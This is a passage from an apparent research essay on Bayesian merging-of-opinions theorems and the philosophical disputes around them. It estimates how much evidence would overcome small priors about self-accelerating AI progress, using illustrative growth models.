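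Bounded errors create a different difficulty. Suppose the panel can date each doubling to within a month and a half. Under D, software doubles every six months, so the fourth doubling comes at month 24. Under E, r is 1.2 and the fourth doubling comes at about month 19.7. The panel must therefore report a date between months 22.5 and 25.5 under D and between months 18.2 and 21.2 under E, and these ranges don't overlap.

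If E is right, the holder of D must now condition on a report that has probability zero under D. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero, so this observer's updated probability is undefined. The requirement of shared evidence also fails, because the open observer can learn from the report and the holder of D cannot. A single report raises the open observer's probability of self-acceleration to one.

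### Gaps that widen and gaps that close

The D and E argument assumed that some long-run event separates the forecasts. We can check this assumption with Shizuo Kakutani's 1948 theorem when the measurements are independent.

Let dₘ(x) and eₘ(x) be the probability densities that D and E give to the measurement in month m, and suppose that neither forecast allows a single measurement that the other rules out. The overlap between the two densities is

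ρₘ = ∫ √(dₘ(x) eₘ(x)) dx

which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they barely overlap. Now multiply the overlaps for all the months together. If the product is positive, D and E are absolutely continuous with respect to each other. If it is zero, they are mutually singular. There is no third possibility, and mathematicians call this Kakutani's dichotomy.

LePage and Mandrekar (1972), in *Equivalence-Singularity Dichotomies from Zero-One Laws*, explain why nothing lies in between. With independent data, an event that no finite number of observations can affect must have probability zero or one. Whether the likelihood ratio eventually sinks to zero is an event of this kind. (The open observer can give a probability of 20% to permanent disagreement because the mixture M does not treat the months as independent. Each measurement changes the open observer's expectations for the next.)

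Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the curves under D and E are gₘ apart in month m. Then ρₘ = exp(−gₘ²/8σ²), and the product of all the overlaps is positive exactly when the sum of the squared gaps is finite.

The rule doesn't depend much on the errors being normally distributed. Shepp (1965), in *Distinguishing a Sequence of Random Variables from a Translate of Itself*, proves that an infinite sum of squared gaps makes the forecasts mutually singular whatever the shape of the errors, provided that they are independent and have the same distribution every month. The other half of the rule, which covers finite sums, needs errors with finite Fisher information, which roughly means a smooth density that is positive everywhere. Bounded errors can fail this condition. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the gap is 1/m, a measurement that follows E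 falls outside D's range with probability 1/(2m). These probabilities add up to infinity, so such a measurement is certain to occur eventually, even though the squared gaps have a finite sum.

If we measure software in doublings, the gap between a self-accelerating curve and an exponential one keeps widening, and the squared gaps add up to infinity. D and E are then mutually singular, so the separating event exists and the earlier argument applies. Even a constant gap of a hundredth of a doubling would be enough in principle. But under a more realistic model of the errors, an unknown bias shared by every measurement could hide that constant gap forever, though it couldn't hide one that keeps widening.

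The gap may not widen forever. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that returns to research get worse as software approaches its limits, so progress slows. Suppose D and E lead to the same ceiling, and the gap between them halves every year once they are near it. The squared gaps then have a finite sum, and D and E are mutually absolutely continuous, so everyone's forecasts merge, including those of the observer with a zero prior.

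This is possible because merging concerns forecasts of observations, and D and E now make nearly the same forecasts. The observers' forecasts can merge even if one observer still gives zero probability to AI research having accelerated itself on the way to the ceiling and the other thinks it very likely.

How likely this is depends on the total evidence. If the gap in month m is 2/m standard deviations, as with the fading bias in the earlier QuantEcon exercise, the squared gaps add up to about 6.6. If E is right, the likelihood ratio in favour of E from the endless record then has a median of only 27. Someone who starts at 20% typically ends up at 87%, and someone who starts at one in a million typically ends up at 27 in a million. There is also a one in ten chance that the record favours D even though E is right. The observers' forecasts merge even though the data never conclusively show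 who was right.

A finite total can still be very large. If the curves are far apart for several years before they converge, those years alone might add hundreds of bits.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The theorem describes what happens as the number of observations grows without limit, so it doesn't apply to the simplest self-accelerating curve. If r stays at 1.2, β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, software becomes infinitely efficient after a little over 46 months. A monthly panel makes 46 measurements before then, and E contains no forecast for the 47th.

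One remedy is to count doublings instead of months. Infinitely many doublings occur before the final date, so a panel that reports after each one would issue infinitely many reports. This works mathematically, but the fiftieth doubling would take about five hours and later ones even less, so no real panel could keep up.

Changing the curve is more realistic. Ord's equation dS/dt = S log S gives superexponential growth that stays finite at every date, so monthly measurements can continue forever. The gap with an exponential curve widens, and the argument about D and E applies unchanged. Alternatively, progress might follow the r = 1.2 curve for a few years and then slow down near a ceiling. Whether D and E are mutually singular then depends on their forecasts for the years after the slowdown. If they forecast different ceilings, the gap never closes and the forecasts are mutually singular.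 If they quickly approach the same ceiling, the forecasts merge and the evidence about self-acceleration is limited to the years before the slowdown.

Another approach gives up on the limit. Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, proves an equation that holds after any finite number of observations. It uses play money again, with one bettor staking one unit against D and another staking one unit against E. With bell-curve errors, they have a joint strategy that guarantees

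ln K₁ + ln K₂ = (g₁² + g₂² + … + g_N²) / 4σ²

where K₁ and K₂ are their holdings after N measurements. Let D be steady growth with a doubling every six months, let E be the r = 1.2 curve, and let the errors have a standard deviation of a whole doubling. After 24 months, the equation guarantees only that one of the bettors has slightly more than doubled the stake. After 36 months, one of them must have multiplied it by about two million, whatever the measurements were. By most standards that would discredit one of the forecasts, ten months before the curve reaches infinity. A version of D with an adjustable growth rate would follow the data more closely and take longer to discredit.

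An observer with a positive prior does learn from the 46 measurements, but merging is no longer guaranteed, because any fixed amount of evidence is too little to overcome a small enough η.

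## What philosophers dispute about the theorem

Critics have long complained that Bayesian reasoning is too subjective. Subjective Bayesians such as Leonard Savage require only that a prior obey the laws of probability, so two scientists can draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment without either breaking those laws. The usual defence is that shared evidence "washes out" differences between priors, and it rests mainly on merging theorems. Philosophers disagree about how far the theorems support this defence and whether the certainty that comes with them is a fault.

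### Washing out

Savage proved an early result of this kind in 1954, for a short list of hypotheses. In 1963 he, Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman wrote that the merging of opinions is "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". The philosopher Patrick Suppes claimed in 1966 that a well-designed experiment will "swamp divergent prior distributions". In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir extended such results to every hypothesis that a formal language containing arithmetic can express, for any two people who give probability zero to the same sentences.

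In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher of science John Earman doubted the defence, partly because of the proviso. Nielsen and Stewart quote his suggestion that decisions about zero priors "help to define scientific communities". If so, opinions within a community will merge, but only because anyone who ruled out different things would count as an outsider. The defence would then not help in disputes between communities, where the charge of subjectivity is most serious.

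Earman also distrusted the words "almost surely", which mathematicians use for "with probability one". He called them "a rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept". The probability is the one the observers themselves assign. Clark Glymour had made a similar point in 1980 about theorems on convergence to the truth, which establish that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will reach it. The narrow-minded coin-watcher, who was sure that the bias was below one half, was certain in this way that opinions would merge, but they did not merge when the bias was 0.6.

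The influence of priors fades as evidence accumulates if people assign different probabilities to the same possibilities, as the sceptic and the optimist did. But the theorem is little help when people disagree about what is possible.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

According to a companion to the merging theorem, a Bayesian must assign probability one to eventually reaching the truth about any hypothesis that the endless data stream would settle. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that this certainty is itself a defect. He thinks it is absurd for some questions.

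Suppose an endless sequence of zeros and ones appears one digit at a time, and an observer must judge whether the sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats some block of digits forever. No finite number of digits settles the question, because any finite string could begin either a periodic sequence or a non-periodic one. For the observer to succeed, Belot therefore requires only that the observer's probability for "periodic" eventually stays at or above one half if the sequence is periodic, and eventually stays below one half if it isn't.

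An observer might give a 50% chance that a sequence of zeros and ones comes from tossing a fair coin, and divide the other 50% among a list of all the periodic sequences. The first on the list gets nine tenths of that half, the second gets nine hundredths, and so on. If the first is all zeros and the record opens with ten zeros, the odds on "periodic" rise to more than 900 to 1. An adversary then chooses each new digit to contradict the most probable periodic sequence that still fits the record. This removes at least nine tenths of the weight on periodic sequences but only half of the weight on the coin, so the odds fall at least fivefold. Five such digits bring them below 1 to 3. The adversary then follows any periodic sequence that still fits until the probability of "periodic" climbs back above one half, and starts contradicting again, so the observer's opinion swings back and forth forever.

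Belot proves that such sequences exist for every open-minded prior, meaning one for which no finite record fixes the answer for good. He also proves that they are typical in a topological sense, which can be explained with a game. Two players take turns extending a sequence, each adding as many digits as they like. The first player wins if the observer eventually settles down on the resulting sequence, and the second wins otherwise. The second player can always win by adding, on every turn, digits that raise the observer's probability above one half and then digits that lower it below one half. Because the second player has a winning strategy, the sequences on which the observer settles down form what mathematicians call a meagre, or negligibly small, set. In this sense the observer fails to settle down on nearly all sequences, yet gives the set of those sequences probability zero.

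Belot acknowledges that any open-minded method has the same trouble, Bayesian or not. He objects that Bayesianism leaves no room for admitting it. The observer can revise the prior to give the adversary's sequence some weight, but the revised prior has failures of its own and gives those probability zero too. Yet Bayesians can be modest about other questions, and readily accept, for example, that they may never learn from a coin's tosses whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter.

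Belot argues that the troublesome sequences cannot be dismissed as sceptical fantasies, like the idea that life is a dream, because the digits eventually refute every false hypothesis about which sequence is appearing. Open-minded priors are also hard to rule out as irrational, because someone tracking a physical system that may be chaotic, such as Saturn's tumbling moon Hyperion, could reasonably think that no finite record would conclusively show whether its motion is periodic.

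Banning open-minded priors would not remove the problem. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of snow every day. We sort the days by whether that probability was at least one half, then compare the average forecast in each group with how often it snowed. Every Bayesian forecaster is certain that the difference between the two will vanish in both groups. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* shows that forecasters fail tests of this kind on typical sequences, whatever their prior.

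The weak point in Belot's argument is the word "typical". Jessi Cisewski and colleagues object in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that his topological standard would itself demand extreme opinions. In the same game, the second player can use every turn to add enough ones to bring their share above 99% and then enough zeros to bring it below 1%. A typical sequence therefore has no long-run share of ones. Someone who treated topological size as a guide to belief would have to be certain that the share of heads in a series of coin tosses will swing between nearly zero and nearly one forever, which nobody expects.

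Failure can therefore be topologically typical without being likely. Nielsen and Stewart returned to Belot's argument in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019) and defended a weaker reading, on which rationality should permit people to think they might fail on such problems but need not require them to expect failure. This version survives the objection about coins, but it applies only to a limited range of questions. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of problems for which convergence to the truth is topologically typical, though every sufficiently complex class also contains problems for which it isn't.

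### Ways to be humble

Adam Elga replied to Belot in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that the charge fails against Bayesians who don't think rationality requires countable additivity. Countable additivity is the rule that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Some Bayesians require this only for finitely many events, a weaker rule called finite additivity.

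An example shows how much humility this allows. Someone picks a whole number N, tosses a fair coin N times, and then lays it heads up every time after that. The observer considers every N equally likely. This is impossible under countable additivity, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity. Under finite additivity, each number can have probability zero even though one of them is certain to be N. After any number of tosses, the observer is then sure that N still lies ahead, so the results so far are as probable as they would be with a fair coin. The likelihood ratio between "heads forever after some point" and "a fair coin throughout" is therefore always 1. An observer who starts with 50% on each hypothesis will stay at 50% however many tosses they see, and knows this in advance.

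The merging theorem does not hold for observers with this humility. If one such observer starts at 20% and another at 80%, they rule out the same events, yet the distance between their forecasts of the entire future stays at 0.6 forever. A Bayesian who answers Belot in this way can no longer use Blackwell and Dubins's result to answer the charge of subjectivity.

*Deceptive Credences* (2020) shows a further problem with the modest credences that Elga and later Nielsen and Stewart proposed. They can be deceptive, which means that they converge to certainty in something false, and this is worse than merely failing to learn the answer. In a variant of the example, the person uses a coin that lands heads 80% of the time for the first N tosses and a fair coin afterwards. The observer gives a 50% chance to this switch hypothesis and a 50% chance to a fair coin throughout. The switch always seems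 to the observer to lie ahead, so the switch hypothesis seems to predict 80% heads on every toss. If the switch actually comes at toss 1,000, the later tosses look fair, and the observer eventually becomes certain that the coin was fair from the start.

Brian Weatherson's reply, *For Bayesians, rational modesty requires imprecision* (2015), accepts Belot's argument against people whose beliefs are single numbers, but holds that it doesn't neatly extend to imprecise Bayesians. They represent a person's belief by a set of probability functions instead of one, an approach described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. Suppose the set contains two functions, one giving probability one to the sequence coming from a fair coin and the other giving probability one to the sequence being periodic. On the question of periodicity, each function gives probability one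 to its own success and to the other's failure. If a person with imprecise beliefs counts as certain only of claims to which every function in the set gives probability one, this person isn't certain that the whole set will reach the truth.

Imprecision can make learning impossible, though. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines the problem that an imprecise credence may stay the same however much evidence arrives. Suppose the set includes every prior strictly between zero and one. Twenty bits of evidence raise a prior of one in a million to 51%, but they also raise a prior of one in a trillion to one in a million. The updated set still includes every value between zero and one, so it hasn't changed. A person with this set of priors has ruled nothing out, yet is as immovable as someone with a dogmatic prior. A narrower set can avoid this problem. If the priors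 run only from one in a million to 20%, the same evidence moves the range to between 51% and more than 99.999%.

Simon Huttegger's *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) keeps ordinary probabilities and reinterprets the theorems. He takes them to describe learning from a large but finite number of observations, with the infinite limit as an idealization. At every finite stage, a Bayesian can be modest and allow some chance of being misled. Suppose someone thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. They must allow a 1 in 2,048 chance that it is fair and lands heads ten times in a row, which would leave them 99.9% sure that it is two-headed. The chance of being misled this way shrinks with each toss but never reaches zero.

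Of the replies, Huttegger's requires giving up the least, since nobody ever observes all of an infinite sequence. It also limits what anyone can claim for washing out. If the theorems matter only for what they imply about finite records, a guarantee of eventual agreement with no time limit is of little use until someone calculates how fast the particular priors in dispute will move.

### Rational polarization

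Shared evidence can also push two Bayesians further apart. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two polling experts forecast an election between two parties, each with two candidates. The first expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning, and the second gives it 58%. Then they learn who won the primaries. The first expert thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate and the second party its stronger one, while the second expert thinks the reverse. Their probabilities move to 33% and 67%. The likelihood ratio of the news, comparing a first-party win with a second-party win, is 0.7 for the first expert and about 1.4 for the second.

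The two experts polarize because they interpret the news differently, although neither assigns any extreme probabilities. The three observers in the first section's table agreed on every likelihood, so no report could push their probabilities in opposite directions.

Learning the same evidence can make two people disagree about a claim they had agreed on. Suppose one person gives a claim G a probability of 10%, the other gives it 90%, and both know that an unrelated coin is fair. Let A be the event that G is true and the coin lands heads, or that G is false and it lands tails. Both people give A a probability of exactly 50%. If the coin lands heads, A is true just when G is, so their probabilities for A become 10% and 90%. If it lands tails, they become 90% and 10%. An imprecise Bayesian whose set of probability functions includes both people's would go from exactly 50% for A to a range of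 10% to 90%, whichever way the coin landed. Philosophers call this dilation, and some consider it another objection to imprecise probability.

Charles Lord and colleagues reported an experiment in 1979 in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty hardened their views after reading the same conflicting studies of whether it deters crime. Lee Ross and Craig Anderson wrote in 1982 that such behaviour contrasts with "any normative strategy imaginable". Nielsen and Stewart's examples refute that claim by showing that Bayes' rule permits the behaviour. The examples don't show whether the people in the experiment reasoned well, because that depends on what those people believed about the studies.

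Nielsen and Stewart's Consensus-or-Polarization Law, from the previous section, shows that endless evidence may not undo the damage. If one person's prior is not absolutely continuous with respect to another's, the first person must give some probability to the two becoming completely and permanently polarized.

The law relaxes absolute continuity only for events that no finite record can settle, but that removes the guarantee of agreement. Nielsen and Stewart conclude that the classic results are partly an artefact of assuming absolute continuity, which is a strong assumption, and they do not see how rationality could require it. A prior is absolutely continuous only with respect to another prior, and they ask whose prior that should be. When there are uncountably many possibilities, no single prior can be the standard for all the others. Bayesians must therefore either accept that good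 reasoning may fail to resolve disagreements or restrict priors by some principle beyond the laws of probability.

This is a good objection to the claim that rationality alone produces consensus, but it doesn't show that absolute continuity is rare among real people. Nielsen and Stewart say that the claim that scientists usually satisfy the condition needs empirical support. So does their own claim that in many cases we have no reason to expect the condition to hold.

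### Whole communities and computable observers

The disputes so far have concerned two people, but Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld extended the theorem to communities in 1990. Suppose a community contains finitely many basic opinions, each absolutely continuous with respect to the others, along with every possible mixture of them. The largest disagreement in the community still shrinks to zero, even though it contains infinitely many opinions. After any record, the forecast from a mixture is still a mixture of the basic forecasts, with different weights. Two mixtures can therefore never be further apart than the two basic forecasts that differ most. Since there are only finitely many pairs of basic forecasts and each pair merges, the mixtures merge too.

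In an infinite community, the largest disagreement may never fall even though any two members will merge. Suppose all members think that a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and every probability strictly between 0 and 1 is some member's prior for 80%. If the bias is in fact 80%, then at every date some members are nearly certain of 80%, while others started with such small priors for it that they are still nearly certain of 20%. The members of this second group keep changing.

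Zaffora Blando (2022), in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, examines what it means for two priors to be compatible when a computer can calculate both. A data stream is algorithmically random relative to such a prior if it passes every test in a certain class of statistical tests that a program can specify. For someone who is sure that a coin is fair, one such test is whether the share of heads tends to one half.

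In the best-known version, due to Per Martin-Löf, a test is a list of sets of data streams. A program can generate the list, and the n-th set has probability at most 1/2ⁿ. A stream fails the test if it belongs to every set in the list. There are only as many tests as there are programs, so there are countably many. The streams that fail at least one test therefore have total probability zero, and almost every stream is random by the observer's own standard, no matter how disorderly its digits look.

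Zaffora Blando proves that if every stream that is random by one computable observer's prior is also random by another's, the first observer is certain that their opinions will merge. If no stream is random by both priors, and neither prior rules out any finite record, their forecasts of the entire future stay at distance one. This happens, for example, when two people are certain of different biases for the same coin.

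The result holds for most standard definitions of randomness. It fails for weak 1-randomness, a very permissive definition under which a random stream need not have the expected long-run share of heads. Two observers can agree on which streams are random in this sense without their opinions merging. This exception supports the underlying idea that opinions merge because the observers expect the same long-run regularities.

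Agreement about Martin-Löf randomness implies absolute continuity, but not the other way round, so it is a stricter condition than Blackwell and Dubins's. The two conditions are equivalent under weak 2-randomness, a slightly stronger definition of randomness. Zaffora Blando's work therefore explains what absolute continuity amounts to for computable observers, but it doesn't make merging easier to achieve, because knowing that they expect different regularities doesn't bring two people closer to agreement.

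### Whether a dogmatic prior is irrational

The statistician Dennis Lindley thought that probability zero should be reserved for logical impossibilities and probability one for logical truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley advised leaving a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese, since otherwise even astronauts returning with samples of it could not change your mind.

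There is a good argument for the rule in terms of bits of predictive accuracy. Suppose someone who is certain that a coin is fair moves one millionth of their probability to a rival hypothesis. They still give every possible record of tosses at least 99.9999% of the probability they gave it before. If the coin is fair, they therefore lose at most 1.4 millionths of a bit over the whole future. If the rival is right and its forecasts stay different from those for a fair coin, there is no limit to how many bits they gain.

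However, the rule can't hold for every possibility. At most ten exclusive hypotheses can each have a probability of one tenth or more, at most a hundred can each have one hundredth or more, and so on. So only countably many exclusive hypotheses can have positive probability, but a coin has uncountably many possible biases. Philosophers call the demand for non-extreme probabilities "regularity". In *Humble Epistemology*, De Canson notes that there are many arguments against regularity and that the arguments for it are notoriously unsatisfactory, and defends a weaker norm called humility.

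A natural compromise is to give positive probability to every range of values instead of every exact value. This works for coins, dice and any other repeated process with finitely many outcomes. But as Belot recounts, David Freedman showed in 1963 that it can fail when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. For any two hypotheses about the chances, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first, yet someone who starts with that prior will approach certainty in the second as they see data generated by the first.

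Hilary Putnam found a different limit in 1963, while criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. Suppose that a learner is computable, meaning that a program can calculate the learner's probability for the next digit from any record of earlier digits. A second program can then run the first, print whichever digit has the lower probability, and repeat. Noguchi's work shows that no prior can learn every sequence. Putnam showed that a program can print some of the sequences that a computable learner cannot learn.

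The learner's prior must give this sequence probability zero. If the sequence had a positive probability ε, every opening stretch of it would have a probability of at least ε. But the learner never gives the correct next digit more than an even chance, so the first n digits have a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ, which eventually falls below any ε. (If the second program can calculate the probabilities only to within one percentage point, one half becomes 0.51 and the argument still works.)

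The excluded pattern can be very simple. After h heads in n tosses, a learner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. If the second program prints heads whenever the learner finds heads and tails equally likely, it alternates heads and tails forever, starting with heads. The learner considers only the coin's bias and never gives the correct result more than an even chance. If we repair the prior by giving strict alternation a weight of 50%, the program instead prints tails, heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, and continues to alternate from there, a pattern the repaired learner also misses.

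In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives positive weight to every computable sequence. Each program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length. But no computer can calculate the resulting forecasts exactly, because no general procedure can tell which programs will keep printing digits and which will get stuck.

Everyone who uses a computable prior therefore excludes something, but this is a poor reason to exclude any particular hypothesis. Once someone has written down the sequence that defeats a learner, the learner's designer can add it to the prior and lose only a fraction of a bit in log score. The same is true of any other hypothesis definite enough to yield forecasts. Even an infinite list of hypotheses can have positive weights throughout, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Cromwell's rule is therefore defensible for hypotheses that someone has stated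 and that logic doesn't refute. Assigning such a hypothesis a probability of zero requires an argument that it is impossible, since even a good argument that it is extremely unlikely supports only a near-zero prior.

Deciding how much weight a hypothesis deserves is harder. Solomonoff's weights depend on the programming language. If a hypothesis takes 20 more bits to express in one language than in another, its weight is about a million times smaller, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which language to use. Two people can both obey Cromwell's rule and still start with odds that differ by that factor, and offsetting that difference takes 20 bits of evidence.

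## Calculating how much data a small prior needs

The merging theorem doesn't limit how long opinions can take to merge. But if we have a prior and a model of the data, we can estimate how long the data will take to overcome the prior, because both can be measured in bits.

### Bits needed and bits supplied

A prior of p means odds of p to 1 − p. A likelihood ratio of (1 − p)/p makes those odds even, so a hypothesis reaches even odds after

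log₂((1 − p)/p)

bits of evidence. A prior of one in a hundred needs 6.6 bits, one in a million needs 19.9, and one in a trillion needs 39.9. Halving a small prior adds only one bit. Once the odds are even, ten more bits bring the probability to 99.9%, whatever the prior was.

How fast data supply these bits depends on how differently the two hypotheses predict the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this difference as the average number of bits that one observation adds in favour of the true hypothesis over its rival. The imaginary panel reports "shorter" with probability 80% if progress is self-accelerating and 20% if it isn't. Each report of "shorter" adds two bits in favour of self-acceleration, and any other report takes two away. If progress is self-accelerating, the average is therefore 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits per report. At that rate, someone who starts at one in a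 million needs about 17 reports to reach even odds. The example in the first section needed only ten because of a lucky unbroken run of "shorter".

The rate can also depend on which hypothesis is true. Suppose a certain kind of breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening each month under one hypothesis and a 0.1% chance under the other. If the first is true, it gains 0.53 bits a month on average, from the occasional breakthrough. If the second is true, it gains only 0.14 bits a month, because a month without a breakthrough is weak evidence.

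For measurements with bell-curve errors there is a simple formula. Let g be the gap between the two forecasts, and scale the errors to a standard deviation of one. According to QuantEcon, a measurement that comes in x above the lower forecast changes the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio by gx − g²/2. If the higher forecast is right, x averages g, so the average change is g²/2. For errors with standard deviation σ, and counting in bits, this becomes

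g² / (2σ² ln 2)

Doubling the gap therefore quadruples the evidence.

If the evidence arrives at an average of 0.1 bit a month, the three priors reach even odds after about 66, 199 and 399 months, or roughly 5.5, 17 and 33 years. These times are averages. With normally distributed data, the total after 199 months has a standard deviation of 7.6 bits, more than six years' worth of evidence.

Cleverer analysis of the same data wouldn't help much. In 1948, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations, on average, than stopping when the likelihood ratio crosses a threshold. Their proof, recounted in *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025), applies to independent observations that follow a fixed distribution.

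Misleading evidence is also unlikely to overcome a very small prior by chance. If a hypothesis is false, the likelihood ratio in its favour averages one, so it can't be large very often. As *Optimal E-Values for Exponential Families* (2024) explains, the chance that the ratio reaches a million is at most one in a million.

### An artificial stream

If AI research is self-accelerating, evidence for this builds up at an increasing rate, because the self-acceleration forecasts move away from an exponential ever faster. In an artificial example, a panel measures AI capability every month, counted in doublings since month zero. Each measurement has an independent bell-curve error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Under the exponential hypothesis, capability doubles every four months. Under self-acceleration, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time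 than the one before.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimated from data, but they resemble assumptions that forecasters have made. In the superexponential case of *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) also assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and their median for the current doubling time was 4.5 months. However, they were forecasting the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In the growth model from the first section, with β = 1, a 10% reduction per doubling corresponds to a returns parameter r of about 1.15.

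The doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, which add up to 40 months, so capability reaches infinity at month 40. The number of doublings by month t is

ln(1 − t/40) / ln 0.9

while the exponential hypothesis gives t/4. Subtracting one from the other gives the gap, and the formula for bell-curve errors turns the gap into bits. The table assumes that self-acceleration is true.

| Month | Doublings, exponential | Doublings, self-accelerating | Expected bits that month | Expected bits so far |
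|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| 18 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 13.1 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 25.6 |
| 22 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 12.5 | 47.6 |
| 24 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 21.0 | 84.8 |

A whole year of measurements supplies one bit. The second year supplies 84, of which 50 come in its last three months.

The table compares waiting times under steady evidence with those in the artificial stream. Its last column gives the first month in which the expected evidence is enough for even odds.

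| Prior | Bits needed | Months at 0.1 bit a month | Month in the artificial stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 20 | 14 |
| One in a hundred | 6.6 | 66 | 17 |
| One in a million | 19.9 | 199 | 20 |
| One in a trillion | 39.9 | 399 | 22 |
| 10^(−100) | 332 | 3,322 | 30 |

Luck changes these dates only slightly. The chance that the record favours self-acceleration by at least 19.9 bits rises from 13% at month 18 to 93% at month 21.

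If the exponential hypothesis is true instead, the same bits of evidence accumulate against self-acceleration. On an average record, someone who starts at 20% falls to 0.3% by month 16.

As in the first section's table, the observers' probabilities move further apart before they converge. If self-acceleration is true and the evidence accumulates at its average rate, the observer who starts at 20% is above 99% by month 17, while the one who starts at one in a million has reached only 0.05%.

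### Why the size of a tiny prior matters so little here

Lowering the prior from one in a million to one in a trillion doubles the bits of evidence needed. If evidence arrives at a steady rate, this doubles the wait, adding almost 17 years. In the artificial stream, it adds two months, because by then each month supplies about ten bits.

Tartakovsky and colleagues give a general rule that covers both cases. Suppose the total evidence after n observations grows roughly as I × ψ(n), where I is a constant. The average time to reach a threshold of B bits is then roughly the n at which ψ(n) = B/I. If ψ(n) = n, this time is proportional to B. If ψ(n) = n⁶, doubling B increases the time by only 12%. The rule is a limiting result for high thresholds and requires ψ to grow faster than a logarithm. Between months 17 and 22 of the artificial stream, the total evidence grows slightly faster than the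 sixth power of time.

A small prior has a limited effect in the artificial stream because the bits needed grow only with the logarithm of how small the prior is, and the time needed grows much more slowly than the bits. More noise also adds little time there. If the errors had a standard deviation of a whole doubling instead of half a doubling, each month would supply a quarter of the evidence. The one-in-a-million prior would then reach even odds at month 24 instead of month 20, whereas at a steady rate it would need 66 years instead of 17.

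These results assume the gap keeps widening. If it stopped growing after month 12, each later month would supply 0.4 bits, and the priors of one in a million and one in a trillion would need until months 57 and 103, respectively.

Being persuaded late also has a practical disadvantage. By the time the observer with the one-in-a-trillion prior reaches even odds, capability is already more than four times the level expected under the exponential hypothesis.

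### What slows the evidence down

The exponential hypothesis in this example is unusually easy to refute because its doubling time is fixed at four months. A real sceptic who saw faster growth would probably revise the doubling time and keep the exponential. Tartakovsky (2024), in *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules*, analyses hypotheses that can be adjusted in this way. Evidence against such a hypothesis accumulates at the rate set by whichever version of it is closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

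After 24 months, the closest exponential that starts from the same level doubles every 3.1 months. Its error is always less than one doubling, and the evidence against it is only 12 bits rather than 85. The three priors now reach even odds at months 22, 26 and 29, or at months 25, 28 and 31 if the sceptic can also adjust the starting level. These figures let the sceptic choose the best line with hindsight. Someone who had to spread a prior over possible growth rates in advance would usually lose a few more bits. Real data can be similarly ambiguous. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four differently shaped trends fit the same benchmark results about equally well.

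A one-off rise in pace is a much stronger rival explanation. Suppose capability doubles every four months until some date and then grows faster at a new constant rate, and the sceptic can choose both the date and the new rate. After 24 months of self-accelerating data, the best fit puts the change around month 11 and the new doubling time at 2.3 months. The evidence against this explanation is then only about one bit, and the three priors don't reach even odds until months 30, 33 and 35.

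This alternative is an ordinary one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, and separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best on three of four measures. Climate scientists face a similar choice between a break and a curve. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) tests for curvature directly, whereas other studies treat warming as a straight line with a single break in the 1970s.

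The data eventually count against the one-off rise because its best-fitting date keeps moving later as the record grows. The date is around month 11 in a record of 24 months, month 14 in a record of 30, and month 19 in a record of 35. A sceptic who had committed to one date would be refuted sooner. A low prior on the one-off rise doesn't help self-acceleration much. If that prior were 10%, someone who gives self-acceleration one in a million would need 16.6 bits of evidence, instead of 19.9, to favour self-acceleration over the rise, and would still have to wait until month 33.

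Errors that persist from month to month, as they do in climate records, also increase the amount of data needed. In *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026), an apparent surge in global warming after 1974 is not statistically significant once the analysis allows for a correlation of about 0.53 between successive errors. The surge would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable.

We can add the same correlation to the errors in the artificial stream without changing their overall size. When the gap between two forecasts is constant, a correlation of ρ multiplies the evidence by (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is 0.31 here. If the evidence had been arriving at a steady 0.1 bit a month, overcoming a one-in-a-million prior would take 54 years instead of 17. The correlation matters less when the gap is widening, because an error carried over from last month can't explain this month's additional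 growth. In the artificial stream, where the gap widens, the wait increases from 20 months to 23.

Finally, the feedback may be weaker. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead of 10% (an r of about 1.07), capability reaches infinity at month 80. The evidence after 24 months falls to 12 bits, and the priors reach even odds at months 22, 27 and 30.

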